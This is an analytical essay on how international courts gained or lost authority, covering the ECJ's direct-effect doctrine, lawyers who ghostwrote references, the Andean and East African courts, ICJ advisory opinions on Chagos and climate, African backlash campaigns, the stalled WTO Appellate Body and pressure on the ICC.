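The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) records that three of the six member states filed arguments against the firm's position. The Netherlands argued that only the Commission or another government could bring an alleged breach before the ECJ, and warned that a ruling for the firm might make states less willing to cooperate. Belgium thought that Dutch constitutional law should settle whether a Dutch judge could disregard a Dutch statute. West Germany saw Article 12 as a promise between states that national legislatures had to carry out. The Commission answered that it would be shocking if individuals had protection against every breach of Community law except one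 by a state. Advocate-General Karl Roemer, whose job was to propose an answer before the judges decided, agreed with the governments that Article 12 placed a duty only on states.

On 5 February 1963 the judges decided otherwise. They described the Community as "a new legal order of international law" in which states had limited their sovereignty in certain fields and individuals held rights. They held that Article 12 created such a right and that national courts had to protect it, even though the Commission could also sue. Lawyers call this direct effect. On the second question, the ECJ said that moving a product to a more heavily taxed heading counted as an increase, and left the Dutch tribunal to establish what duty had actually applied in 1958.

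Direct effect allowed many more people and companies to enforce the treaty. The Commission had a limited staff and political reasons not to sue a government over a single tariff heading. An importer contesting a customs bill had a strong reason to bring a case, and a national court could now rule in its favor.

That left open what happens when a national parliament passes a conflicting law after the country has joined the treaty. Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, owned shares in an electricity company that Italy nationalised in 1962. He refused to pay a small electricity bill and argued that the nationalisation broke the treaty. Early in 1964, Italy's Constitutional Court held that the later Italian statute prevailed. Costa did not get the nationalisation undone, but in July, in *Costa v ENEL*, the ECJ ruled that national law, whatever its date, could not override Community law. The treaty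 contained no such clause. The judges reasoned that common rules would mean little if each parliament could exempt itself by passing a new law. Maastricht University's *Van Gend en Loos case* describes the first judgment as making European law part of the law that national judges enforce, and *Costa* as extending this to cases where national authorities try to deviate from it.

Scholars disagree about how much of this the ECJ invented. Joseph Weiler, a leading theorist of European law, has argued that ordinary methods of treaty interpretation could have produced the same result in *Van Gend en Loos*, and that the states took the decisive step when they ratified such an unusual treaty. Rasmussen calls the judgment a revolution because neither the treaty nor earlier case law fully accounts for it. He is more convincing on what the governments wanted, since they had just cut back individuals'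 access to the ECJ. But national judges routinely applied other treaties, and Rasmussen reports finding no document that settles what the negotiators intended for Article 12 in national courts. The governments may not have considered the question.

The judges also had help from Dutch law, Dutch litigants and the Commission. Reforms of the Dutch constitution in 1953 and 1956 had already given priority over national law to treaties that need no further legislation, so Dutch firms and their lawyers looked for ways to use the new European rules. Late in 1961 they began a run of customs cases that produced five references to the ECJ. In May 1962 the Dutch supreme court accepted that the ECJ could decide whether a treaty article had direct effect. The ECJ therefore announced its doctrine in a case from a country whose judges had to change relatively little to apply it. Michel Gaudet, the head of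 the Commission's legal service, had wanted a constitutional reading of European law since the 1950s. The Commission's submissions in *Van Gend en Loos* already argued that European rules should prevail over later national laws, a position the ECJ adopted in *Costa*.

Even so, the doctrine stayed fragile for two decades because it depended on national courts to refer cases to the ECJ and apply its rulings. Rasmussen dates its full effects to the period after the Single European Act of 1986, a treaty amendment that committed governments to completing the common market. The ECJ needed national judges to take up its famous judgments before it gained its later authority.

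### Who persuaded the national judges

The ECJ could not force national judges to send it questions. Burley and Mattli argued that judges did so because it gave them power over national legislation, and this was the standard explanation for a long time. A judge who disliked a decision of the national supreme court could also ask the ECJ for a different answer. Weiler and Alter gave versions of the same account, which scholars call the judicial empowerment thesis.

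In *The Ghostwriters*, Pavone (2022) argues that most national judges did not want this power. He began his research in 2015 expecting to meet ambitious judges. But one fell asleep during an interview with him, and others advised him to look at the lawyers instead, as he told Krzyżanowska (2022) in *Ghostwriting the European Union*.

He then conducted 353 interviews with lawyers, judges and law professors during fifteen months of fieldwork in Italy, France and Germany. According to *Politics of Ghostwriting Lawyers*, the book's opening chapter, he chose those countries partly because scholars had built the empowerment thesis on them, so it ought to hold there if it holds anywhere. He mapped where references to the ECJ came from, picked twelve cities with very different numbers of references, and watched judges at work where he could. He also obtained more than 100 original case files from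 the 1960s and 1970s. The ECJ had refused researchers access to its archives for decades and only began moving these files to a public archive in 2014.

The 134 judges he interviewed described three obstacles. Few knew much European law. The body that governs the Italian judiciary held its first training course on the subject in 1993, 36 years after the founding treaty. In a 2011 survey of more than 6,000 European judges, three-fifths said they did not know how to refer a case to the ECJ. Judges were also short of time, and drafting a reference could take a week they needed for ordinary cases. Finally, their promotion depended on senior judges who might resent a junior colleague for bypassing them. One French administrative judge said she would consider it almost professional negligence to depart from her supreme court in this way.

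Pavone's *Renouncing Power and Resisting Change* gives an example from a conversation. Two appeal judges in Bari had a case on which Italy's highest civil court and the ECJ had given opposite answers. They could have asked the ECJ for a ruling that would bind their superiors, which the empowerment thesis treats as an opportunity. Instead they used a rarely applied procedural filter to declare the appeal inadmissible. One of them explained that otherwise they would have had to write a treatise on European law. Such a conflict between authorities can also protect officials who do nothing. Alter and colleagues point out that people can ignore an international court and still claim to respect the law, as long as a rival authority supports them.

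Pavone credits a small number of lawyers with getting cases past these obstacles. He traced the early litigation to twelve teams. All their members had lived through the Second World War, and many wanted to use law to limit the power of states. By the end of the 1970s, a handful of such lawyers accounted for nearly half of all references from the three countries. They looked for clients willing to break a national law that conflicted with European law. In court, they gave the judge a memo explaining the basics, and often a complete draft of the questions to send to Luxembourg.

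*Donà v Mantero* (1976) is an extreme example of a lawyer arranging a test case. Wilma Viscardini, a lawyer from the small Italian town of Rovigo, had worked for the Commission in Brussels and thought that Italy's ban on foreign footballers broke the rules on free movement of workers. She arranged for Mario Mantero, a friend who had once run the local football club, to ask her husband, Gaetano Donà, to advertise for players in a Belgian sports magazine. Mantero then refused to reimburse the cost, saying the club could not hire foreigners anyway. Donà sued before a justice of the peace who was also a family friend. Viscardini later told Pavone that she wrote the briefs for both sides and the judge's order sending the case to the ECJ. The ECJ used the case to extend free movement to professional athletes.

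The ECJ had made such cases easier in *Van Gend en Loos* by saying it would not examine why a national court had chosen its questions or whether they were relevant to the dispute. A lawyer therefore had to persuade only one judge, at any level, to refer a question, and the ECJ would normally have to answer it.

The case files are the strongest part of this evidence because they do not depend on lawyers' later recollections of their own importance. The judges' testimony is also fairly persuasive, since people seldom exaggerate their ignorance of the law. The testimony is more recent than the events it helps to explain, but Pavone answers that law schools taught almost no European law in the 1960s, so judges would have known even less then, which seems right. The share of references is harder to interpret. Even if a few lawyers were behind nearly half, others were behind the rest, and a judge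 who signs a lawyer's draft has still agreed to send it. The justice of the peace in *Donà* was a practising lawyer with no judicial career to protect, so the case is poor evidence that lawyers overcame the resistance of career judges, though it is excellent evidence of what Viscardini did.

Pavone found more support for the career obstacle by comparing courts within France. Judges in the administrative courts, which the Council of State tightly controls, were less willing to turn to the ECJ than judges in the civil courts, whose hierarchy is looser. Judges who used European law to assert themselves tended to have some freedom already. Part of the empowerment thesis therefore still holds, because power did attract some judges, but most needed somebody else to do the work and reduce the risk. Alter's *Jurist Advocacy Movements in Europe* (2009) had already placed the early judgments in the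 context of organised associations of European lawyers.

Use of the ECJ then spread very unevenly. An earlier draft of Pavone's chapter, *The Politics of Ghostwriting Lawyers*, counts the references that local courts, excluding supreme courts, made in his twelve sites between 1964 and 2013.

| Country | More than 100 references | Fewer than 100 references |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Rome 246, Milan 102, Genoa 101 | Trento and Bolzano 46, Palermo 19, Naples 15, Bari 12 |
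| France | Paris 129 | Marseille 4 |
| Germany | Hamburg 178, Munich 127 | Berlin 74 |

Marseille is one of the largest cities in France, but its courts referred only four cases to the European Court of Justice in fifty years. Pavone attributes such differences to where lawyers could make money from European law. From the late 1980s, corporate law firms took over the methods of the early idealist lawyers and used them for clients who could pay. These firms settled in rich commercial cities, where judges grew used to receiving references already drafted by teams of specialists. In poorer cities, lawyers worked alone on local disputes and thought that specialising in European law would leave them unemployed. The raw counts also reflect other factors, such as lawsuits against ministries being concentrated in capital cities. Still, they pose a problem for Stone Sweet's theory that rulings attract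 litigants who produce more rulings, because this cycle occurred where there was a market for such litigation and hardly started in much of Italy and France.

Quiet work in court had limits too. Pavone compares two Italian disputes that caused public anger. In 1991 the ECJ ruled against the dockworkers' monopoly on labour in the port of Genoa, and Italy eventually complied. In 2015 European orders to destroy thousands of old olive trees because of a plant disease met hardening resistance. Pavone attributes the difference to the Genoa lawyers, who campaigned for compliance in the press as well as in court, while nobody did the same for the tree-felling orders. The lawyers' campaign may be part of the explanation, but people also sympathise differently with a union defending its monopoly than with farmers losing hundred-year-old trees, and two cases are too few to tell which mattered more.

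### Caution in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights started with a politically riskier subject than customs duties. Complaints about detention or torture involve soldiers, police and emergencies, and some Western European governments were fighting to keep colonies around the time they signed the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950. Governments protected themselves by making two important parts of the Convention optional: the right of individuals to bring complaints against them and the Court's jurisdiction. A separate commission also screened every complaint before it could reach the Court.

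The Court opened in 1959, after eight states had accepted its jurisdiction. Its first case, *Lawless v Ireland*, came from a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army whom Ireland had detained for five months without trial. In 1961 the judges asserted the power to review whether an emergency justified such detention, and found that this one did. Ireland won, so it had little reason to contest the power. The Court heard only a handful of cases in its first decade and did not find a state in breach until 1968.

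The early judges and commissioners included former diplomats and politicians, who developed the law slowly and took care not to frighten governments whose participation was voluntary. Mikael Rask Madsen, one of the three scholars who devised the test of authority in fact, calls this approach legal diplomacy. Britain accepted individual complaints and the Court's jurisdiction in 1966, after it had given up most of its empire. France did not ratify the Convention until 1974 or allow individual complaints until 1981.

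By then the Court had become much bolder. In *Golder v United Kingdom* (1975), about a prisoner whom officials had stopped from consulting a lawyer, it found a right of access to a court that the Convention does not spell out. In *Tyrer v United Kingdom* (1978), about the birching of a teenager on the Isle of Man, it called the Convention a living instrument that judges must read in the light of present-day conditions. A year later, in *Marckx v Belgium*, it ruled against Belgian family law for treating children born outside marriage as inferior. A 1998 reform required every member to accept individual complaints and the Court's jurisdiction. Membership was by then spreading across the former communist states, well before the pressure governments have put on the Court since 2012.

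The Court gained authority after a cautious start, but other changes may explain why. By the 1970s the colonial wars had ended, and human rights had become a popular cause that politicians wanted to be associated with. Caution may have helped the Court survive until conditions improved without doing anything to improve them, so its history doesn't establish that a new court should begin by letting governments win. It is also hard to tell from historical accounts whether a judge was holding back or sincerely agreed with the government, a problem that later researchers approached statistically.

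The ECJ's early years are also evidence against a general rule about how cautious a court must be. It announced a far-reaching doctrine in 1963, but the case concerned a customs duty on resin, and member states could not escape the court's jurisdiction by declining to renew an optional declaration. The Strasbourg court's cases had higher stakes, and its defendants could leave that way. How much caution a court needs probably depends on both the stakes and how easily states can leave its jurisdiction.

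### Trademarks in the Andes

The Andean Tribunal of Justice allows a better comparison, because it succeeded in one field and struggled in others with the same judges, treaty and member states. Governments in the region modelled it closely on the ECJ and adopted the preliminary reference procedure. It began work in Quito in 1984 and now serves Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru.

In 2009 Laurence Helfer, Alter and María Florencia Guerzovich reported that the Tribunal had issued more than 1,400 rulings, making it the world's third most active international court. More than 90% of the rulings concerned intellectual property. A typical case began when a national agency refused to register a trademark or registered one that a competitor thought too similar to its own. The disappointed company went to a national court, which asked the Tribunal to interpret the Andean rules. The Tribunal sent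 its answer to the judge, and it then went to the agency.

The agencies are the main reason these rulings had an effect beyond the companies involved. In the 1990s the Andean states created or reformed their patent and trademark offices, partly under American pressure to protect intellectual property. The offices' professional staff had to decide thousands of applications under vague regional rules. They wanted guidance, and a ruling helped them defend a decision to an angry applicant or a minister. When the Tribunal required them to examine applications properly and give reasons, they did so for later applications as well as the one in dispute. They also followed the Tribunal when it was inconvenient. Drug companies, backed by Washington, wanted patents on new uses for known medicines, but the Tribunal ruled that Andean law did not allow them, and the agencies refused to grant them.

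Outside intellectual property, the Tribunal heard far fewer cases and had much less effect. Governments gave themselves exceptions to the common trade rules or quietly broke them, and few firms sued. No comparable agency needed the Tribunal's answers every day. Alter and Helfer compared the Tribunal with the ECJ and concluded that judges expand the law when officials, national judges and organised lawyers support them, and that a similar legal design does not make up for the absence of that support. This agrees with Pavone's evidence from Europe, where the same procedure produced hundreds of references from one city and four from another.

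The size of the docket can overstate the Tribunal's authority, though, because national courts of last instance must refer questions of Andean law to it. A large part of its caseload therefore reflects how many companies fight over trademarks. How the agencies handle later applications is better evidence. But it is hard to know how much their professional staff contributed to the Tribunal's authority, because intellectual property also had wealthy litigants and little public controversy. In another field, powerful industries might capture a new expert agency.

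### Opinions that bind nobody

Advisory opinions are a hard test of whether a court can have an effect without a binding order. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has recently given two on subjects of great political importance.

Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, and later removed the inhabitants to make way for an American base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. Mauritius could not sue Britain at the ICJ without Britain's consent, because Britain's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with members of the Commonwealth. So Mauritius went to the UN General Assembly, which voted 94 to 15 in 2017 to ask the court for an advisory opinion. On 25 February 2019 the ICJ advised, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and had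 to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. That May the General Assembly demanded that Britain leave within six months. Britain did not leave, replying that the opinion was not binding.

The opinion next mattered in a case between Mauritius and the Maldives over their maritime boundary, to which Britain was not a party. The Maldives objected that no judge could draw the boundary while Britain still claimed the islands. In January 2021 a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected the objection. It accepted that an advisory opinion is not binding, but held that the ICJ's findings still had legal effect and treated Mauritius as the coastal state. It drew the boundary in 2023. Maintaining the claim had begun to put Britain at a disadvantage, because another tribunal now treated the question of sovereignty as settled.

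Britain opened negotiations with Mauritius in November 2022, and in May 2025 they signed a treaty that would give Mauritius sovereignty over the whole archipelago. Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for 99 years at an average cost of about £101 million a year. British ministers defended the deal partly by arguing that further legal defeats could endanger the base. But the treaty could take effect only after ratification, and in January 2026 President Trump publicly attacked it, though his administration had earlier welcomed it.

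The opinion seems to have worked more as a focal point than as an order that Britain obeyed. It gave other governments and judges a common answer to who owned the islands, and Britain's position became harder to maintain each time one of them acted on it. The diplomatic campaign by Mauritius and its African allies had started before the opinion and would have continued without it, so the opinion cannot fully explain the outcome. The terms also reflect British and American power, since Britain negotiated to keep the island it cared about most, six years after the ICJ had told it to leave all of them.

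The second opinion is broader. Law students in the Pacific began a campaign that the government of Vanuatu took up, and it led the General Assembly to ask the ICJ in 2023 what international law requires of states on climate change. On 23 July 2025 the court unanimously rejected the argument of several large emitters that the climate treaties contain all of a state's climate obligations. It found that states also have a general duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that national climate plans must reflect a state's highest possible ambition. A government that fails to act with proper care, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be breaking international law, and may owe compensation if an injured state can prove that the failure caused its injury.

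No single state can carry out this opinion the way Britain could leave the Chagos Islands. Its practical effect depends largely on whether national judges use it to interpret laws that do bind their governments. Climate lawyers began citing it almost immediately. In January 2026, in a case Greenpeace brought, a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had not done enough to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island, from climate change. The ruling was one of the first major national climate judgments against a government after the opinion.

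The ICJ deserves little credit for that result. The Dutch supreme court had ordered the government to cut emissions in 2019, and in 2024 the Strasbourg court had ruled that Switzerland's weak climate policy breached the human rights convention, so Dutch judges already had enough law to rule as they did. Better evidence would be a case in a country without those precedents, where a judge relied on the opinion to reach a result that national law had not already supported and the government then changed its policy.

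## Courts that stalled, split or lost authority

East Africa's regional court has an uneven record like the Andean Tribunal's. Human rights groups often bring cases to it, but businesses hardly ever do.

### Why East African businesses stay away

The East African Court of Justice opened in Arusha, Tanzania, in 2001 as the court of a regional trade bloc. Anyone living in a member state can use it to sue a member government. The bloc's treaties forbid trade barriers such as slow customs procedures, import licences and police roadblocks, which cost companies in the region a great deal. Yet Gathii (2016), in *Variation in the Use of Subregional Integration Courts*, found that only four of the about sixty cases the court had decided by June 2013 were about the treatment of businesses, and none of those four relied on the regional trade rules.

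Businesses had an easier route than going to court. The East African Business Council, the main regional lobby, has observer status in the bloc and an office in the same town as the bloc's secretariat. It helped write a scheme in which national committees list trade barriers and report them to the bloc's Council of Ministers, whose decisions bind governments. Large companies also sell to governments and do not want to sue a customer. The court could offer them little, because it can declare that a government broke the treaty but cannot award damages. A company called Modern Holdings sued after its perishable goods expired during a dispute over warehouse charges in Mombasa. The judges dismissed the case because the defendant was the port authority and not a member state. An official at the Business Council cited the case to Gathii as a sign that the court could not help companies.

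Most small traders work informally on spoken agreements and know nothing of the regional rules. Some people also profit from the barriers, including producers who face less competition and police officers who take bribes at roadblocks.

Human rights groups have used the court heavily, though with a weaker legal basis. The treaty leaves the court's jurisdiction over human rights to a later date, which governments kept postponing. In *Katabazi* (2007), Ugandan security men had seized several defendants at the High Court just after it granted them bail. The East African judges held that they could apply the treaty's commitment to the rule of law even if the same facts also amounted to a human rights violation. Gathii found that governments objected to the court's jurisdiction in every such case, lost, and went on defending themselves.

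The East African Law Society, the regional bar association, filed three cases at the East African Court of Justice in 2011 alone and lent lawyers to other plaintiffs. The judges had sought support from such groups between 2001 and 2005, when they had no cases. Many of these plaintiffs sued more to get a public finding against a government than because they expected it to obey. Gathii criticises the authority-in-fact test because it leaves out this use of a court. He credits the court with intermediate authority in human rights, though only among an urban elite.

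The human rights cases may put businesses off. Business Council officials strongly implied to Gathii that they did not want to be linked with a court known for confronting governments. The officials are not neutral, since the Council backs the scheme that competes with the court, but later events fit what they said. By 2013 some of the barriers that the scheme had removed were coming back in other forms, and business leaders asked for binding rules. The original draft of the law allowed a complaint to the court as a last resort, but the version that passed left the court out. *An Appraisal of the Functioning and Effectiveness* is more pessimistic than Gathii, arguing that the court has struggled to establish its authority even in human rights and that most of its cases have had little influence on regional integration.

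### One human rights treaty in three countries

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has seven part-time judges and decides about fifteen disputes a year for much of Latin America. With so few cases, it can influence most people only if national judges and officials apply its rulings to disputes that never reach it. Huneeus (2016), in *Constitutional Lawyers and the Inter-American Court's Varied Authority*, compared how far this had happened in Colombia, Chile and Venezuela.

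Colombia adopted a new constitution in 1991 and created a Constitutional Court that citizens could petition directly. Several of its early judges were law professors who regarded human rights treaties as part of the constitution. Their successors have cited Inter-American Court rulings against Nicaragua, Suriname, Paraguay and Ecuador when reviewing Colombian laws that affect indigenous people, although the Inter-American Court had never ruled against Colombia on that subject. During the peace talks with the FARC guerrillas, both the rebels and the right-wing opponents of the talks based arguments on the Inter-American Court's amnesty rulings. Huneeus rates that court's authority in Colombia as extensive, even though as of 2016 Colombia had never fully complied with a judgment against it.

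Chile complies with the court's judgments more than Colombia does, but the court has less influence on Chilean law and politics. Chile took steps to comply with all seven judgments against it, fully complied with two, and amended its constitution after the first, which concerned the censorship of a film. Chilean judges cited the court timidly and mostly in connection with cases against Chile. The country still had the constitution of the Pinochet dictatorship, and the small circle of politicians who reformed it in 2005 took little interest in human rights treaties. The most influential legal adviser to that reform thought the Colombian approach gave judges too much discretion.

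Venezuela's 1999 constitution was among the most favorable in the region to human rights treaties. It gives them constitutional rank and lets them prevail over the constitution itself when they protect people better. But the clause's author belonged to the opposition, and President Hugo Chávez kept lawyers like him out of government and off the Supreme Court. Many of Chávez's opponents then took their complaints to the Inter-American system. In 2008 the Inter-American Court ordered Venezuela to reinstate three judges who had lost their posts after ruling against the government. The Venezuelan Supreme Court declared the order unenforceable and urged the government to leave the American Convention on Human Rights. The government did so, and the withdrawal took effect in September 2013.

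Huneeus concludes that the court's authority spreads beyond the parties where lawyers who favour this view of constitutional law find political allies. The comparison is good evidence that a generous treaty clause is not enough, but weaker evidence that the lawyers made the difference. Chávez also took control of the judiciary, and judges who risk dismissal for ruling against the government are unlikely to apply foreign judgments against it, whatever legal theory they hold. Colombian governments had their own reason to embrace human rights treaties, because doing so helped repair a reputation damaged by massacres.

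Colombia was not open to every international court. In November 2012 the ICJ awarded Nicaragua a large area of sea that Colombia had claimed, and within days Colombia announced its withdrawal from the regional treaty that had given the ICJ jurisdiction. *Treaty Exit and Latin America's Constitutional Courts* contrasts Colombia, where the government went to the courts for help, with Venezuela, where the high court pressed the government to leave a treaty.

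### When criticism becomes backlash

In April 2019 Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Paraguay issued a joint declaration asking the Inter-American system to leave states more room to decide for themselves. IGSD's *Conventionality Control Memorandum* (2026) covers the declaration in its survey of how these countries receive the Inter-American Court's law. The five governments criticised the court but did not propose to take away any of its powers. Their declaration fell short of backlash, which is organised resistance that aims to curb, defund, leave or close a court.

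Backlash in this sense is less common than the complaints suggest. Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016), in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, report that most supposed examples are angry speeches or suggestions that nobody seriously pursues. When governments amend the treaties behind international courts, they usually give the courts more power. The three African campaigns they studied were serious exceptions. The courts they targeted were all young and open to suits by private parties, and changing any court's powers required a consensus of its member states.

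| | West Africa | East Africa | Southern Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling that provoked the campaign | Torture and detention of a Gambian journalist, June 2008 | Kenya's choice of members for the regional legislature, November 2006 | Zimbabwe's seizure of white-owned farms, November 2008 |
| Time until members decided together | About 16 months | About 1 month | About 45 months |
| Result for the court | No change | New appeals chamber, short deadlines for filing, more grounds for removing judges | Private parties lost the right to sue |
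| Did the government comply? | No | Yes | Mostly no |

A government's success in restricting a court did not depend on whether it obeyed the court's ruling. Kenya held a fresh election to the regional legislature, as the East African judges required, but it also persuaded its neighbours to restrict the court. The Gambia ignored the West African court's judgment and tried to change that court, but failed.

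The campaign in Southern Africa began with Michael Campbell, a white farmer who sued Zimbabwe in 2007 at the Tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of fifteen states. The Tribunal ordered Zimbabwe not to evict him while the case was pending, and supporters of President Robert Mugabe later kidnapped and beat him. In November 2008 the judges ruled that Zimbabwe had discriminated against white farmers, denied them access to the courts and failed to compensate them. They accepted that redistributing land might be lawful, but found that much of the land had gone to members of the ruling party. Mugabe called the ruling "absolute nonsense", and the Tribunal twice reported his defiance to the SADC summit of heads of state.

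Zimbabwe's justice minister argued that the Tribunal had never legally existed because too few states had ratified its protocol. An outside expert later rejected this, but the argument distracted the other governments from sanctions. Mugabe had more success by blocking appointments. Five judges' terms were about to end at the time of the August 2010 summit, and renewing the terms required every government's consent. The governments ordered a review of the Tribunal and did not renew them, which left four judges, too few to accept new cases.

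Ministers of justice repeatedly proposed compromises that would have kept private lawsuits, and Mugabe blocked each one. By mid-2013 the contracts of the remaining judges and staff had run out. In August 2014 the summit adopted a new protocol that allows only states to sue. The Tribunal's old judgments still had some force in South Africa, where Campbell's lawyers used the courts to collect a modest sum from Zimbabwe. In 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the country's president had acted unlawfully by joining in suspending the Tribunal.

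Alter and colleagues attribute the different results to the help each court received. In West Africa, officials in the bloc's secretariat told judges and campaigners about the Gambian proposals and the meetings that would discuss them. Eleven organisations issued a joint protest, and a leading lawyer filed an emergency suit. A committee of legal experts then advised against the changes, and the justice ministers agreed. In Southern Africa, Tribunal officials got 48 hours' notice of the May 2011 summit on the court's future. Several people also told the researchers that secretariat staff had helped Zimbabwe misreport what summits decided.

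This explanation of the Gambia's defeat is persuasive, but it understates a difference in the rules. A judge on the West African court stays in office until replaced, so the Gambia could not have emptied that court by refusing to agree on appointments. The SADC protocol had no rule for a term that ended without a replacement. Sympathy for land reform also helped Zimbabwe. A former official of the regional lawyers' association recalled Zimbabwe's warning to other leaders that "if it happens to us, it happens to you next". Few leaders would have given that warning over the torture of journalists, which was the issue in the Gambia's cases.

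### The rise and paralysis of the trade court

The WTO lost its appeals court in a similar way, though the country responsible was the United States, the world's largest economy. Under GATT, the system before 1995, a panel's report became binding only if all members agreed to adopt it, so the losing government could block it. Losing governments often accepted reports anyway, but they could block them in the disputes they cared about most.

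The WTO agreement reversed the rule. A report now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Because governments had given up their veto, they added an Appellate Body, with seven members serving four-year terms, to guard against bad panel decisions. Many governments accepted this bargain partly to restrain the United States, which had been punishing trading partners on its own judgment under Section 301 of its Trade Act.

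Governments and trade lawyers quickly treated the Appellate Body as the supreme court of trade. Its best-known success came in November 2003, when it ruled against American tariffs on imported steel. The ruling permitted the European Union to retaliate, and the EU had already prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American products. Under that pressure, President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month.

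American officials came to resent the Appellate Body even though the United States won many of the cases it brought. They complained that it treated its own past decisions as precedents, missed its 90-day deadline and invented obligations governments had not accepted. Several rulings limited American duties on goods that foreign companies sold below cost. A 2011 ruling made it harder to impose extra duties on Chinese goods whose makers had received cheap supplies or loans from state-owned firms. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for a South Korean member and openly criticised decisions he had joined. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked all appointments. An appeal needs three members, and on 11 December 2019 only one remained.

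WTO panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can now appeal to the empty Appellate Body. A panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so the case stops there. This move, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void, gives losing governments back the veto they had before 1995. The director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In February 2026 the United States appealed a panel ruling on its clean-energy tax credits to the Appellate Body, which it keeps empty, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

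Some governments have rebuilt the appeal stage among themselves. Under an interim arrangement that began in 2020, they promise to send appeals against one another to arbitrators and to accept the result. By March 2026, 61 of the WTO's 166 members had joined, and the arrangement had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The WTO's director-general said that its success should not be judged by the number of appeals, because members have also promised not to appeal "into the void", which would block a panel's report. This is reasonable, since a losing government may accept a report that it can no longer block. But the arrangement binds only governments that join, and the United States has not joined.

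WTO members still use the dispute system, but much less than before. They brought 22 new disputes in the two years before that count, compared with nearly forty in 2018 alone. Some 130 members support the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats, but on 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the appointment process for the 100th time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026 reduced dispute settlement reform to a "footnote", a phrase quoted in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams). In November, Brazil requested a panel on American duties imposed under Section 301, the law that the 1995 bargain was partly meant to restrain (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*).

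American officials still cite judicial overreach as a reason for the block, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. In 2019 a New Zealand ambassador drafted principles that addressed most of the specific complaints, including those about the deadline and the use of precedent, but the United States rejected them. By 2026 it was telling other members that it did not think even a reformed system would be viable, Third World Network reported. The rulings gave Washington real grievances, but because it refused a remedy, it seems no longer to want a binding court. China's rise is a likely reason, because American officials came to believe that the rules could not restrain a state-led economy and that the Appellate Body was stopping the United States from restraining it alone.

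### Arrest warrants without police

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It opened in 2002 and had 125 member states at the start of 2025. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not members. The court has a following among lawyers and activists, and many countries have copied its definitions of crimes into national law. But it cannot hold a full trial without the accused present, and it relies on governments to arrest suspects.

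Much of the ICC's record has therefore depended on governments. Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir visited several member states after the court issued a warrant for him in 2009. In 2015 a South African judge ordered the authorities to keep him in the country, but they let him fly home. South Africa's appeal court later held that this was unlawful. By 2023 the South African government was more cautious. Vladimir Putin, under an ICC warrant since March, stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg that year. He visited Mongolia, another member, in 2024 without being arrested. Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, under a warrant since November 2024, visited Hungary in April 2025, and the Hungarian government announced it would leave the court.

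The arrest of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 shows how quickly a government's position can change. Duterte had withdrawn the Philippines from the ICC in 2019, while the court's prosecutor was examining killings in his campaign against drugs. The ICC's legal claim over killings committed before the withdrawal stayed the same throughout. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., at first refused to cooperate, but after the two families fell out, Philippine police arrested Duterte and put him on a plane to The Hague.

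The United States has attacked the court from outside. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and by the end of that year his administration had imposed them on eight judges and three prosecutors. The sanctions freeze assets and forbid Americans to provide services to the people named. Their effects reach far beyond the United States, because banks, card companies and software firms elsewhere depend on American business. The judges still refused to withdraw the warrant for Netanyahu in July 2025, but the sanctions have made it harder to work for the court.

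Fewer states have left the International Criminal Court than have threatened to. Burundi left in 2017. South Africa and the Gambia gave notice in 2016 but cancelled it the next year. The Gambia did so after President Yahya Jammeh, who had fought the West African court, lost power. Hungary gave formal notice in June 2025, to take effect a year later. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced in September 2025 that they were leaving immediately, although the statute requires a year's notice. The court loses authority over governments that leave, but most members have stayed, and Ukraine joined in 2025.

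The ICC has never been able to count on governments to surrender the people they protect, so it would be misleading to describe all this as a decline from earlier strength. But it now issues warrants for leaders of powerful states and their allies, which gives more governments a reason to test its weakness.

### Pressure on the Strasbourg court

Governments mostly obey the European Court of Human Rights but want it to demand less of them. In early 2012 Britain held the rotating chair of the Council of Europe, the organisation of states to which the court belongs. British politicians were angry about the judgment on prisoners' votes and a new ruling that stopped Britain from deporting the radical preacher Abu Qatada to Jordan. The court also had a backlog of about 150,000 applications. At a conference in Brighton that April, Britain sought tighter limits on which cases the court could hear.

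Other governments and campaign groups resisted, and the Brighton Declaration was milder than British officials had wanted. It led to a treaty amendment, in force since August 2021, that shortened the deadline for applications from six months to four. The amendment also added a statement to the Convention's preamble that states have the primary responsibility for protecting rights and a "margin of appreciation", or some freedom to choose how. Judges had developed the margin of appreciation decades earlier.

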